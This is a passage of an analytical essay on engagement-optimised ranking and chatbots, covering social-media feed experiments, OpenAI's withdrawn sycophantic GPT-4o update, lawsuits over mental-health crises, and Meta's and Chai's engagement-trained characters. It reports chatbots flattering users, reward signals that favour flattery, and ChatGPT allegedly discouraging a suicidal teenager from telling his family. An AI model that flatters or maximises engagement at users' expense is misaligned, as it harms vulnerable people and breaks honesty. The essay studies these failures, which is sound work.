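An A/B test of raising p from 0 to 1/2 would show sessions 20% longer, although the user's benefit had fallen by 40%. Sessions could also reach seven items because the content had improved. If p stayed at 0 and q rose to 6/7, the user would see seven items with a net benefit of 3.5 instead of 0.5. Return visits do not distinguish these cases. The user keeps coming back as long as the net benefit is above zero, so the company gets no warning until the user quits.

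Moreish content is not always worse for people. If the items that hook users also tend to be more enjoyable, engagement and benefit rise together up to a point, after which only engagement rises. The model therefore shows that a company could harm its users by an honest mistake, without drifting toward commercial goals, but it does not show how often this happens. It also leaves out addiction, in which past use changes what a person wants later.

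### What users say they want

One way to look for the two selves is to compare the posts a ranking selects with the posts people say they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) made this comparison with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person first. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

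The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD) overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets alone. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD each, enough to move a typical tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. After reading the ranked tweets, people felt worse about their opponents by 0.17 SD. They also felt more of every emotion measured, including anger and happiness. The researchers had expected ranked tweets to make readers happier and less angry, since companies keep the changes that bring people back.

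Participants rated the tweets ranked by Twitter slightly higher overall (0.06 SD) but the ranked political tweets lower (0.18 SD). Participants gave these ratings immediately after reading, so the ratings do not show whether the feelings lasted.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as before. Ranking by stated preferences might therefore narrow what people read about politics. But the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's own ranking, and polite tweets from opponents may have been scarce.

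In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults who arranged their own news feeds saw about as much content from the other political side as the engagement-maximising feed showed. Their feeds were also less similar to that feed than randomly ordered feeds were. If engagement were only a noisy guide to what they wanted, their feeds should have been closer to the engagement ranking than random ones were.

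### Turning the ranking off

Ratings of single posts cannot show whether years of ranked feeds change a person's politics. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 US election. They had predicted that this would reduce polarization, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

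Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the change reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. People also saw 70% more posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook and 20% more on Instagram. But the researchers detected no change in polarization or other political attitudes.

The experiment compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that Facebook had altered through emergency measures around the November election. The company made 63 such changes while the experiment was running. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* showed that these measures reduced misinformation in the comparison group. In a hypothetical example, if 2% of posts in the altered ranked feed and 3.4% in the chronological feed were untrustworthy, the chronological feed would look 70% worse. If the ranked feed normally contained 4%, the chronological feed would have been 15%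 better.

The project's independent rapporteur told the editor of Science that Facebook had announced its changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely among themselves, Courthouse News reported. Guess and colleagues answered the criticism in a letter to the journal.

The criticism weakens the finding about untrustworthy posts most. It weakens the finding about attitudes less, since people still spent a fifth less time on Facebook without any measurable change in their politics. But the experiment did not test engagement ranking alone. The ranked feed also used many terms besides engagement, and "chronological" feeds in such tests usually keep some quality filters, as Cunningham and colleagues point out.

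### Turning the ranking on

A chronological feed also keeps the accounts that a person started following because of the ranking. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by switching some users from a ranked feed to a chronological one and others the opposite way. In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between the two feeds. Without X's involvement, the researchers paid 4,965 active American users to stay on one of them, chosen at random, for about seven weeks.

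Of these users, 3,759 had been on the ranked feed. Moving some of them to the chronological feed did not change their political views, in line with the result at Meta. The other 1,206 had been on the chronological feed. Switching some of them to the ranked feed raised their engagement by 0.14 SD and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. About 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Neither switch changed party loyalty, polarization or well-being.

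Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Posts in the ranked feed had on average almost five times as many likes as posts in the chronological feed. Conservative posts were 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, liberal posts were 3% more likely, and posts from news organisations were 58% less likely. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in their chronological feed. Meta's participants had used ranked feeds for years before the experiment, so turning ranking off for three months may have removed little of its influence.

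Only 24% of users had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment, and they were older and more educated than the rest. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but people who choose to avoid a ranked feed may react to it more strongly for reasons the researchers didn't measure.

The conservative shift is also weak evidence against engagement as an objective, because X's owner could have favoured conservative posts for other reasons. An earlier experiment makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) summarises a study that Twitter staff and academics ran before Elon Musk bought the company, using a chronological feed for about 2 million users. The study found that the ranked feed already amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but it found no sign that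 the feed amplified extreme groups.

### Changing the order of hostile posts

Other researchers have changed one element of the feed at a time. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,256 American users of X, recruited in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. About 11% of the posts people saw expressed at least four of the eight. The researchers observed the feeds for three days, then changed them for seven.

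In one experiment, with 727 people, Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down the feed and cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529, they added such posts and raised exposure by 23%. Participants rated the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with people whose feeds stayed the same, those who saw fewer hostile posts rated it 2.1 degrees warmer, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with at least three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The margins of error are wide, and the gain in warmth could be as small as 0.15 degrees or as large as 4.

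Seeing fewer hostile posts also lowered anger by about 5 points on a 100-point scale while people were reading, but the effect on emotions was gone by the end of the study. 74% of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The changes had no statistically significant effect on visits, time spent or reshares, but this is only weak evidence that a company could make them without reducing engagement. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of posts, against 0.74% in the comparison group. The experiment was too small to distinguish this difference of more than a third from chance. A platform could find out whether it was real by testing the changes on millions of people.

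It is also unclear how far engagement ranking is responsible for the hostile posts. In this data, political posts drew more engagement than others, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Milli and colleagues, by contrast, found that Twitter's ranking showed angrier political tweets than the chronological feed did. The two results may be compatible, because a ranked feed contains only posts the ranking has already selected, so the moderate posts in it are unusually engaging. Cunningham and colleagues warn of this problem for any study that looks only at the posts a platform chose to show.

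### Six months on three platforms

In the largest and longest of the independent tests, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American users from September 2024 to February 2025. They assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' own rankings or to one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers. One alternative moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another also moved down insults and outrage. The others added trustworthy news, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or posts that broke political stereotypes.

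Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 SD and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees. The researchers tested ten main outcomes. If the tests were independent and no ranking had any effect, there would be a 40% chance of at least one result passing the usual 5% threshold. A false alarm is less likely because all five alternatives had effects in the same direction, and the overall effect is similar in size to what Piccardi and colleagues found.

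People spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Facebook's result is consistent with a ranking that already maximised time. X's result suggests that its ranking did not, and that X could have slightly increased use while slightly reducing hostility. These figures cover only desktop use, so people may have made up the difference on their phones.

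The alternatives also made users' experience slightly worse, by 0.038 SD on a four-question index. Most of the decline came from adding news and from adding posts that broke stereotypes, perhaps because these displaced posts that people valued. Adding news reduced hostility as much as any alternative did, so making a feed less divisive may also make it less pleasant.

### What platforms learned from other signals

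Besides switching to a chronological feed, companies can add other signals to an engagement-based ranking score. The two-selves model shows why asking people might help. In the example above, both sessions are seven items long, but the one with a benefit of 0.5 contains on average two items the reflective self did not want, while the one with a benefit of 3.5 contains none. A survey asking whether each item was worth the time would distinguish them.

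Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used surveys about individual items. Platforms, including YouTube, use models to predict the missing answers. On one platform the predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. Predicted answers can still be useful. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

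Surveys are proxies too, and companies choose the questions. Workshop participants said that people rarely give anything but the top two ratings on a five-point scale, and that small changes in wording affect the answers. A company can also try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a change it already wanted to make.

Quality scores, which rate an item regardless of who is looking at it, have the best evidence of a long-run commercial benefit. Facebook removed some of these scores from the ranking for a random group of users, and those that penalized clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements mattered most. After one month the group saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active. YouTube saw the same pattern over a shorter period when it demoted tabloid videos. Watch time fell at first and later rose above the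 comparison group's.

Removing Facebook's quality terms would have looked like a success in a launch test of one or two weeks. That conclusion would have misjudged the interests of both the company and its users, a mistake that longer tests can correct. The evidence for surveys is weaker. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with higher long-term retention, but nobody had published clear proof.

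Letting people set their own preferences has mostly failed because so few do it. On most platforms, no more than a few per cent of people use the ranking controls. On Instagram, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

Interviewing people about what they want in a feed may work better than giving them a settings menu. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred feeds built from such interviews over the baseline feed overall, though many still chose the baseline. Those who specified their wishes by hand in a structured format showed no clear preference.

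### Beliefs and well-being

Changes to ranking rarely move broad attitudes or well-being by more than 0.05 SD within six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people compared the MSI ranking with the older one after six months and found no difference in general well-being, the benefit Facebook had publicly promised. The trials on X and the six-month test on three platforms also found no effect on well-being.

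These averages, like the one for leaving Facebook, may hide larger effects on a few people. YouTube's engineers have designed a recommender to reduce unhealthy viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it. Effects on a group that small would barely change an average across all users.

Like ordinary A/B tests, the experiments also don't measure any effect on what politicians and publishers write, such as the harsher posts that Polish parties described. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce hostility more than their test did, because it would give those writers different incentives. Testing this would require comparing whole countries or cities instead of individual users, and nobody has done so yet.

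In the deactivation experiments described earlier, people who left Facebook for six weeks felt slightly better, while in the ranking experiments, the mood of people who stayed and saw different posts did not measurably change. The gap is small and the studies differ in many ways, but it is what one would expect if any harm to mood came more from the time people spend on a platform than from the order of its posts. If so, an engagement objective could affect mood mainly by keeping people there longer.

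## ChatGPT: user feedback, return rates and the flattering model of 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong, and The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees about ChatGPT's effects on its users. These sources show how users' approval figured in the training reward, the choice of which version to release, and the company's growth goals.

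### The release and the rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For the April update, engineers built many candidates with slightly different training recipes and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported for the Times that one candidate, known internally as HH, then stood out in A/B tests. Four employees told them that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

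Before the release, the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH in what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team said it felt off. It prolonged conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI gave the numbers more weight than this judgement and began the release on Thursday 24 April, finishing it the next day.

Users complained at once. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, known as GG, which dated from late March. This took about 24 hours.

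The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some had worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if the team discussed the problem informally and the formal review recorded only vague unease, in which case the release process did not take into account everything staff knew.

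### How approval can outweigh the other signals

OpenAI trains its models on a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI defended the signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because a person may press it for a correct answer or a pleasant one, and usually does so before acting on the advice. Somebody who opened the cereal cafe and lost money would be unlikely to return to the conversation and change the rating. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI accepted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

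The update also changed how the model used memory (details that ChatGPT keeps from a user's earlier conversations) and added newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI has not published its reward weights, so the following example uses invented numbers.

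Suppose that a user describes a bad business plan, and that the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The reward is

reward = primary signal + w × approval signal

The candid answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and the flattering one scores 0.6, a lead of 0.40. On the approval signal they score 0.5 and 0.8. If w is 0.5, approval adds 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 more to the flattering answer, so the candid answer still leads by 0.25. Suppose the changes to memory and data each reduce that lead by a further 0.15.

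A common form of reinforcement learning limits how far training may move the model from its starting point. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, the best result under that limit is

odds of the flattering answer = e^(−lead/β)

Here β is a constant that sets how strict the limit is, and a smaller β allows training to move the model further. With β = 0.1, the model ends up flattering this often:

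| Changes included | Lead of the candid answer | Share of answers that flatter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 2% |
| Any one | 0.25 | 8% |
| Any two | 0.10 | 27% |
| All three | −0.05 | 62% |

The primary signal favours candour by 0.40 in every row, and it loses influence only because the other signals now favour flattery. OpenAI tests many adjustments independently before combining them into one update. Engineers who tested each change separately would have seen flattery rise from 2% to 8%, which is easy to miss without a test designed to find it.

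This explanation is incomplete, because GG also flattered people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI still went back to GG, partly to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the thumbs-based reward was new in April, it cannot explain the flattery in a model released in March. OpenAI may have used ratings in some other form before then, since its first account describes them as a normal part of training. Or flattery may have built up over several releases because OpenAI kept choosing candidates that people came back to, as in the earlier example of selection by return visits. The published evidence does not settle which happened.

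### Why the tests missed it

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it used the same kind of evidence as the reward. OpenAI compared the versions by thumbs ratings, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, a model trained on those ratings will flatter more and also do better in the test. Facebook made a similar mistake when it judged a proposed repair to its MSI ranking by the effect on MSI.

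OpenAI's other quantitative tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, which the company's published rules for its models discouraged. OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

Users in the A/B test liked HH, but the most vocal users hated it after release. An average can be positive even when a large minority is annoyed, and people in a test do not know what has changed. After the release, users could also compare examples, and a flattering answer that seems pleasant on its own looks absurd next to a dozen others. OpenAI has not published the test results, so outsiders cannot tell how well the public complaints represented the views of most users.

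OpenAI promised to treat personality problems such as sycophancy as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results are good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, offer an opt-in early trial, and give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Long-term satisfaction is a better proxy than an immediate rating, but the company still has to infer it from what users do or report, so a user who is content with months of bad advice will raise the measure.

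### Daily users as a goal

At first, OpenAI did not closely track how often people used its products. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 the company hired an audience-measurement firm, which it later bought, to track use by the hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues objected because they were used to judging work by how impressive a research demonstration was. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success, and HH did well on it. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, Turley said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 and 700 million in early August. The flattering versions were the default for much of that time, but they were also better at mathematics and coding, so the growth is not evidence that flattery attracts users.

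Some OpenAI staff had worried about this kind of product years earlier. In 2020 the company supplied the language model behind Replika, an app for creating artificial friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested the model with questions about suicide and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave detailed, disturbing guidance. Other employees argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. Krueger later said the harm to some users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

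In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026.

GPT-5's reception also worried the company's managers. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, according to four people with access to it. He wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

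A target for daily users rewards both wider use and stronger habits, because it can be met by increasing either. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. If each of them used it three days a week, then roughly 343 million people used it on an average day, and the target would add 17 million. OpenAI could reach it by finding 40 million new weekly users with the same habits, or by persuading existing users to come on 3.15 days a week instead of 3, which is about one more day every seven weeks. The daily total would rise by the same amount either way.

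### "Healthy engagement"

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Two months before the Code Orange, it wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, which it took as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. In January 2026, as it prepared to test advertisements, OpenAI went further in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026): "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". The researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned over the decision to test advertisements.

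The denial and the target are compatible, since a company can pursue daily users without caring how long they stay. There is also a good argument for measuring return visits rather than minutes. A person who gets a correct answer in 30 seconds adds almost nothing to time spent, but may come back tomorrow because the answer was quick and right. Microsoft's engineers preferred sessions per user to queries per user at Bing for similar reasons. OpenAI pointed out that a subscription business benefits when customers find the product worth paying for over years.

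But return visits are engagement too, and the denial does not cover them. In the two-selves model described earlier, the return rate can stay steady while the benefit to users falls. A person who depends on a chatbot for company will also come back every day. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* introduced joint research in which the team surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may use ChatGPT more, so this does not prove that use made them worse. But it suggests that people who are doing badly are unusually common among the most frequent users, who would be counted as successes if the return rate were the measure.

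The Code Orange memo set a company goal, but nothing published shows that engineers included return visits in the training reward. The HH release shows how such a goal can still shape the model, when managers pick the candidate version that brings the most users back.

### The cases in the press and in court

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. One man came to believe he lived in a computer simulation, and another that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Adam Raine, a California teenager who had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork, started discussing suicide with it in March 2025 and died in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him practical instructions in its last messages.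 Digital Trends, citing a Wall Street Journal report of 10 October 2026, reported at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting that followed long conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Other companies' models were also involved in some of these cases.

At that point plaintiffs had filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, and more followed within days. On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases, with many allegations resembling those Meta had settled in August (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The same week Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three suits in San Francisco. One concerns a 15-year-old boy who died by suicide, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to maximise engagement (IT-Online, 2026, *New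 lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*). The families have gone to court there over whether the law can hold a chatbot's developer responsible for such deaths (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes several suits, and flattery matters more to some than to others. In the Greenwich case, a former technology worker in Connecticut killed his mother and himself, and the lawyers argue that ChatGPT's responses worsened his mental health crisis. The alleged behaviour resembles the fault OpenAI found in HH. The widow of a man killed in the shooting at Florida State University argues instead that ChatGPT failed to recognise a threat, which has little to do with seeking approval. In a third suit, a man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence.

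Causation remains unproven. Millions of people would have had suicidal thoughts or delusions in 2025 even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would have talked to one. The Times's 50 cases became known because something went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often that happens. In the Raine case, OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes any harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product. These plaintiffs have evidence that Instagram users usually lack, a record of every sentence the software wrote. The record can show that an answer was dangerous, but not what the person would have done without it.

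It is also unclear how much of this harm, if ChatGPT caused it, came from the fault that OpenAI admitted. HH was the default for only a few days, but most of the reported crises developed over weeks or months, and Raine first discussed suicide with ChatGPT before HH's release. The suits therefore mostly concern other versions of GPT-4o, and OpenAI has never explained in comparable detail why those versions flattered users. It has acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency, and that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

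### OpenAI's own estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the share of users who show signs of distress. The table adds the number of people each share would represent if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Some people appear in more than one row.

| Sign in a conversation | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Score on hard test conversations, GPT-5 of August and of October 2025 |
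|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% and 92% |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% and 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% and 97% |

These figures count people who show a sign, whatever its cause, so they don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. They are also uncertain, because rare events are hard to detect. Suppose that 500 of every million users are in a psychotic or manic crisis. A detector that finds 400 of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everybody else, about 300 people, would report 700 per million, or 0.07%, and more than 40% of the people it flagged would be false alarms. If a detector instead raised no false alarms but found only half of the real cases, a reported rate of 0.07% would mean a true rate of 0.14%. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and warned that its estimates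 could change materially.

Mental health professionals told the Times that the company might be understating the risk. They pointed to studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. If ChatGPT's users are typical, 40 to 120 million of them might be unusually susceptible to constant agreement, and a psychosis detector would not flag most of them.

The scores in the last column measure how often answers met OpenAI's own standards on conversations chosen because models tend to fail them, so they do not describe ordinary use. Language models did the grading, according to an addendum to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5. By these automated scores, failures on psychosis and mania fell by almost 90% in two months, from 73% to 8%. Human clinicians found a smaller improvement, judging that the October model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, depending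 on the subject. The two comparisons use different baselines and conversations, but the gap is still a reason to trust the clinicians more, because a company that trains a model on its own written standards can expect it to score well when software applies those standards. However, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Sycophancy since GPT-4o

Outside tests support the claim that the newer models are safer. In October 2025 Common Sense Media, which advises families on media, and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI also found a large improvement, except in how the model responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

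Reports from October 2026 also described improvements in later models. OpenAI said that GPT-5 had reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found that a later model, GPT-5.2, was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, was less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. The last two findings are more credible than OpenAI's because neither group was selling a model.

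OpenAI also reported that its newer models followed safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. But the people most at risk have long conversations, and if failures were independent, a conversation with 50 responses would contain at least one failure about 39% of the time.

A year after the Code Orange, the models flattered people less, and the number of weekly users had grown from 800 million to more than 900 million. This counts against the simplest account of commercial drift, in which a growth target makes the product steadily more flattering. But regulators, lawsuits and bad publicity were also pushing OpenAI toward less flattering models, and nobody outside the company knows how it would have weighed safety against daily users without that pressure.

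### The document on relationship advice

The improvement on crises does not extend to everything people ask about. On 29 November 2026 Hill reported on an internal document that an OpenAI employee had given her. Clubic's *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils* reports that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations ask for life advice, and almost half of those concern difficulties with other people. OpenAI's model behaviour team had found that ChatGPT could inflame users' emotions and gave firm answers to questions nobody can answer, such as whether a partner's love will return. According to Infobae, ChatGPT also began its analysis before it had enough context.

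The share, half of 15% or about 7%, is much higher than OpenAI's earlier public figure. A study the company released in 2025 found that 1.9% of conversations concerned relationships, feelings or personal reflections, as The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reported. People may have begun to ask for such advice far more often, or the two documents may define it differently. OpenAI did not publish the internal document, so outsiders cannot check. It is also not known how many people act on the advice.

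Anthropic found the same weakness in Claude, which agreed too readily with the user in about a quarter of the relationship conversations Anthropic studied, according to Ámbito's *Cerca del 15 % de los chats de ChatGPT piden consejos*. The problem is therefore not unique to OpenAI or its growth targets, and laboratory studies have found that people tend to reward agreement from many different models.

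Ratings and return visits are especially poor guides to this kind of answer. The chatbot has only the user's account of a quarrel, and the partner, who is best placed to say that the account is unfair, is not there to rate the answer. A user whose anger the chatbot has confirmed may press thumbs-up and come back the next day. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a different measure, the MentalHealthBench test, which it built with more than 80 psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries. It assesses whether a model asks for enough information, respects the user's right to decide and recognises when somebody needs professional help.

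## Meta's AI characters: a chatbot trained for engagement

OpenAI says that it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. Meta has been more open about pursuing engagement with the AI characters that people can design and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, published in March 2026, Nie and colleagues state their goal as "improving user engagement breadth and depth". They compare the work to climbing a hill of unknown shape, where height represents engagement.

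This goal makes more sense for a character than for an assistant. People want correct answers from ChatGPT, but they talk to a pirate character mostly for fun, and people who enjoy a conversation tend to continue it. Lonely or confused people may continue it too, and a message count doesn't distinguish them from people who are enjoying themselves.

### From live chats to the next model

Nie and colleagues built 15 versions, starting from Llama 3.1, Meta's general-purpose language model. They tested the first seven mainly inside the company before the public launch on 29 July 2024, and had added eight more by March 2025.

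Work on each new version of the chatbot began with users' conversations with the current version. Software removed material that failed privacy and safety checks, removed near-duplicates, and balanced the rest so that no character supplied more than 3% of the sample. Paid annotators then read a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and chose the more engaging reply. They also marked replies that refused a harmless request or repeated a stock phrase. Engineers filtered out pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, because a reward model trained on them might score replies higher just for being longer.

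The engineers trained reward models on these choices, then trained the chat model to write replies that scored well. Candidates that passed the company's internal checks went into a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic on the new model and 10% on the current one. The engineers used conversations with the released model in the next round. In one test, training on conversations from the latest model instead of older ones raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%.

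Annotators often disagreed about which reply was more engaging. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies. When all three agreed, a trained reward model matched their choice about 71% of the time, compared with 67% for a model without this training. The trained model matched only about 60% of single annotators' choices, where guessing would match 50%. The reward was therefore based on a weak signal, which is relevant to what went wrong in version 12.

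### Breadth and depth

The A/B tests measured two things. Breadth is the average share of days in the test week on which a user engaged with the characters, counting everyone in the group. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all, which Nie and colleagues illustrate with the number of messages sent:

breadth = average over all users of (days active ÷ 7)

depth = total messages ÷ number of users who sent at least one

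Suppose a group has three users. In one week, Ana chats every day and sends 140 messages, Ben chats on three days and sends 10, and Cal never chats. Breadth is (7/7 + 3/7 + 0) ÷ 3, or 48%, and depth is 150 ÷ 2 = 75 messages. If a new model bores Ben and he doesn't chat at all, breadth falls to 33% but depth rises to 140, although nobody sends more messages than before. A gain in depth is therefore convincing only if breadth has not fallen.

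The report gives changes in both measures but not their starting levels. If the average user chatted on one day a week, the largest gain in breadth, 8.8%, would mean about one extra day every 11 weeks.

### Why users' behaviour came second

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict what users would do after a reply. One prediction, p(continue), is the probability that the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes. Others covered "love" reactions, thumbs up, thumbs down and written feedback.

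These predictions came second to annotators' preferences. The team kept only p(continue) and thumbs up, and used them to help choose training examples. Training directly on these signals had predictable faults. Users often gave no rating when a character asked a clarifying question and pressed thumbs up on the final answer, so the thumbs model gave higher scores to long answers than to clarifying questions. Users also tended to press thumbs up at the end of a chat, when characters say flattering goodbyes. Nie and colleagues compare this with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Ratings varied between kinds of chat, such as romantic role-play and image-making, so a model could predict them well by recognising the kind of chat and ignoring the quality of the reply.

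Relying on annotators may have given users some protection. A reply that would keep a user chatting because they are in love with the character or unable to sleep won't especially appeal to an annotator comparing two replies in a stranger's chat. But users' behaviour still decided which models succeeded, because breadth and depth were the launch metrics.

Three years earlier, Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, had made the opposite choice and taken its reward from users' behaviour alone. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, argued that annotators are slow and expensive and find it hard to rank replies by engagement. One reward model predicted whether the user would keep chatting, another whether the user would accept a reply without pressing the button for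 a new one, and a third both together. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

Chai tested each reward model on a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared these groups with one whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users returning on day 30 |
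|---|---|---|
| User keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
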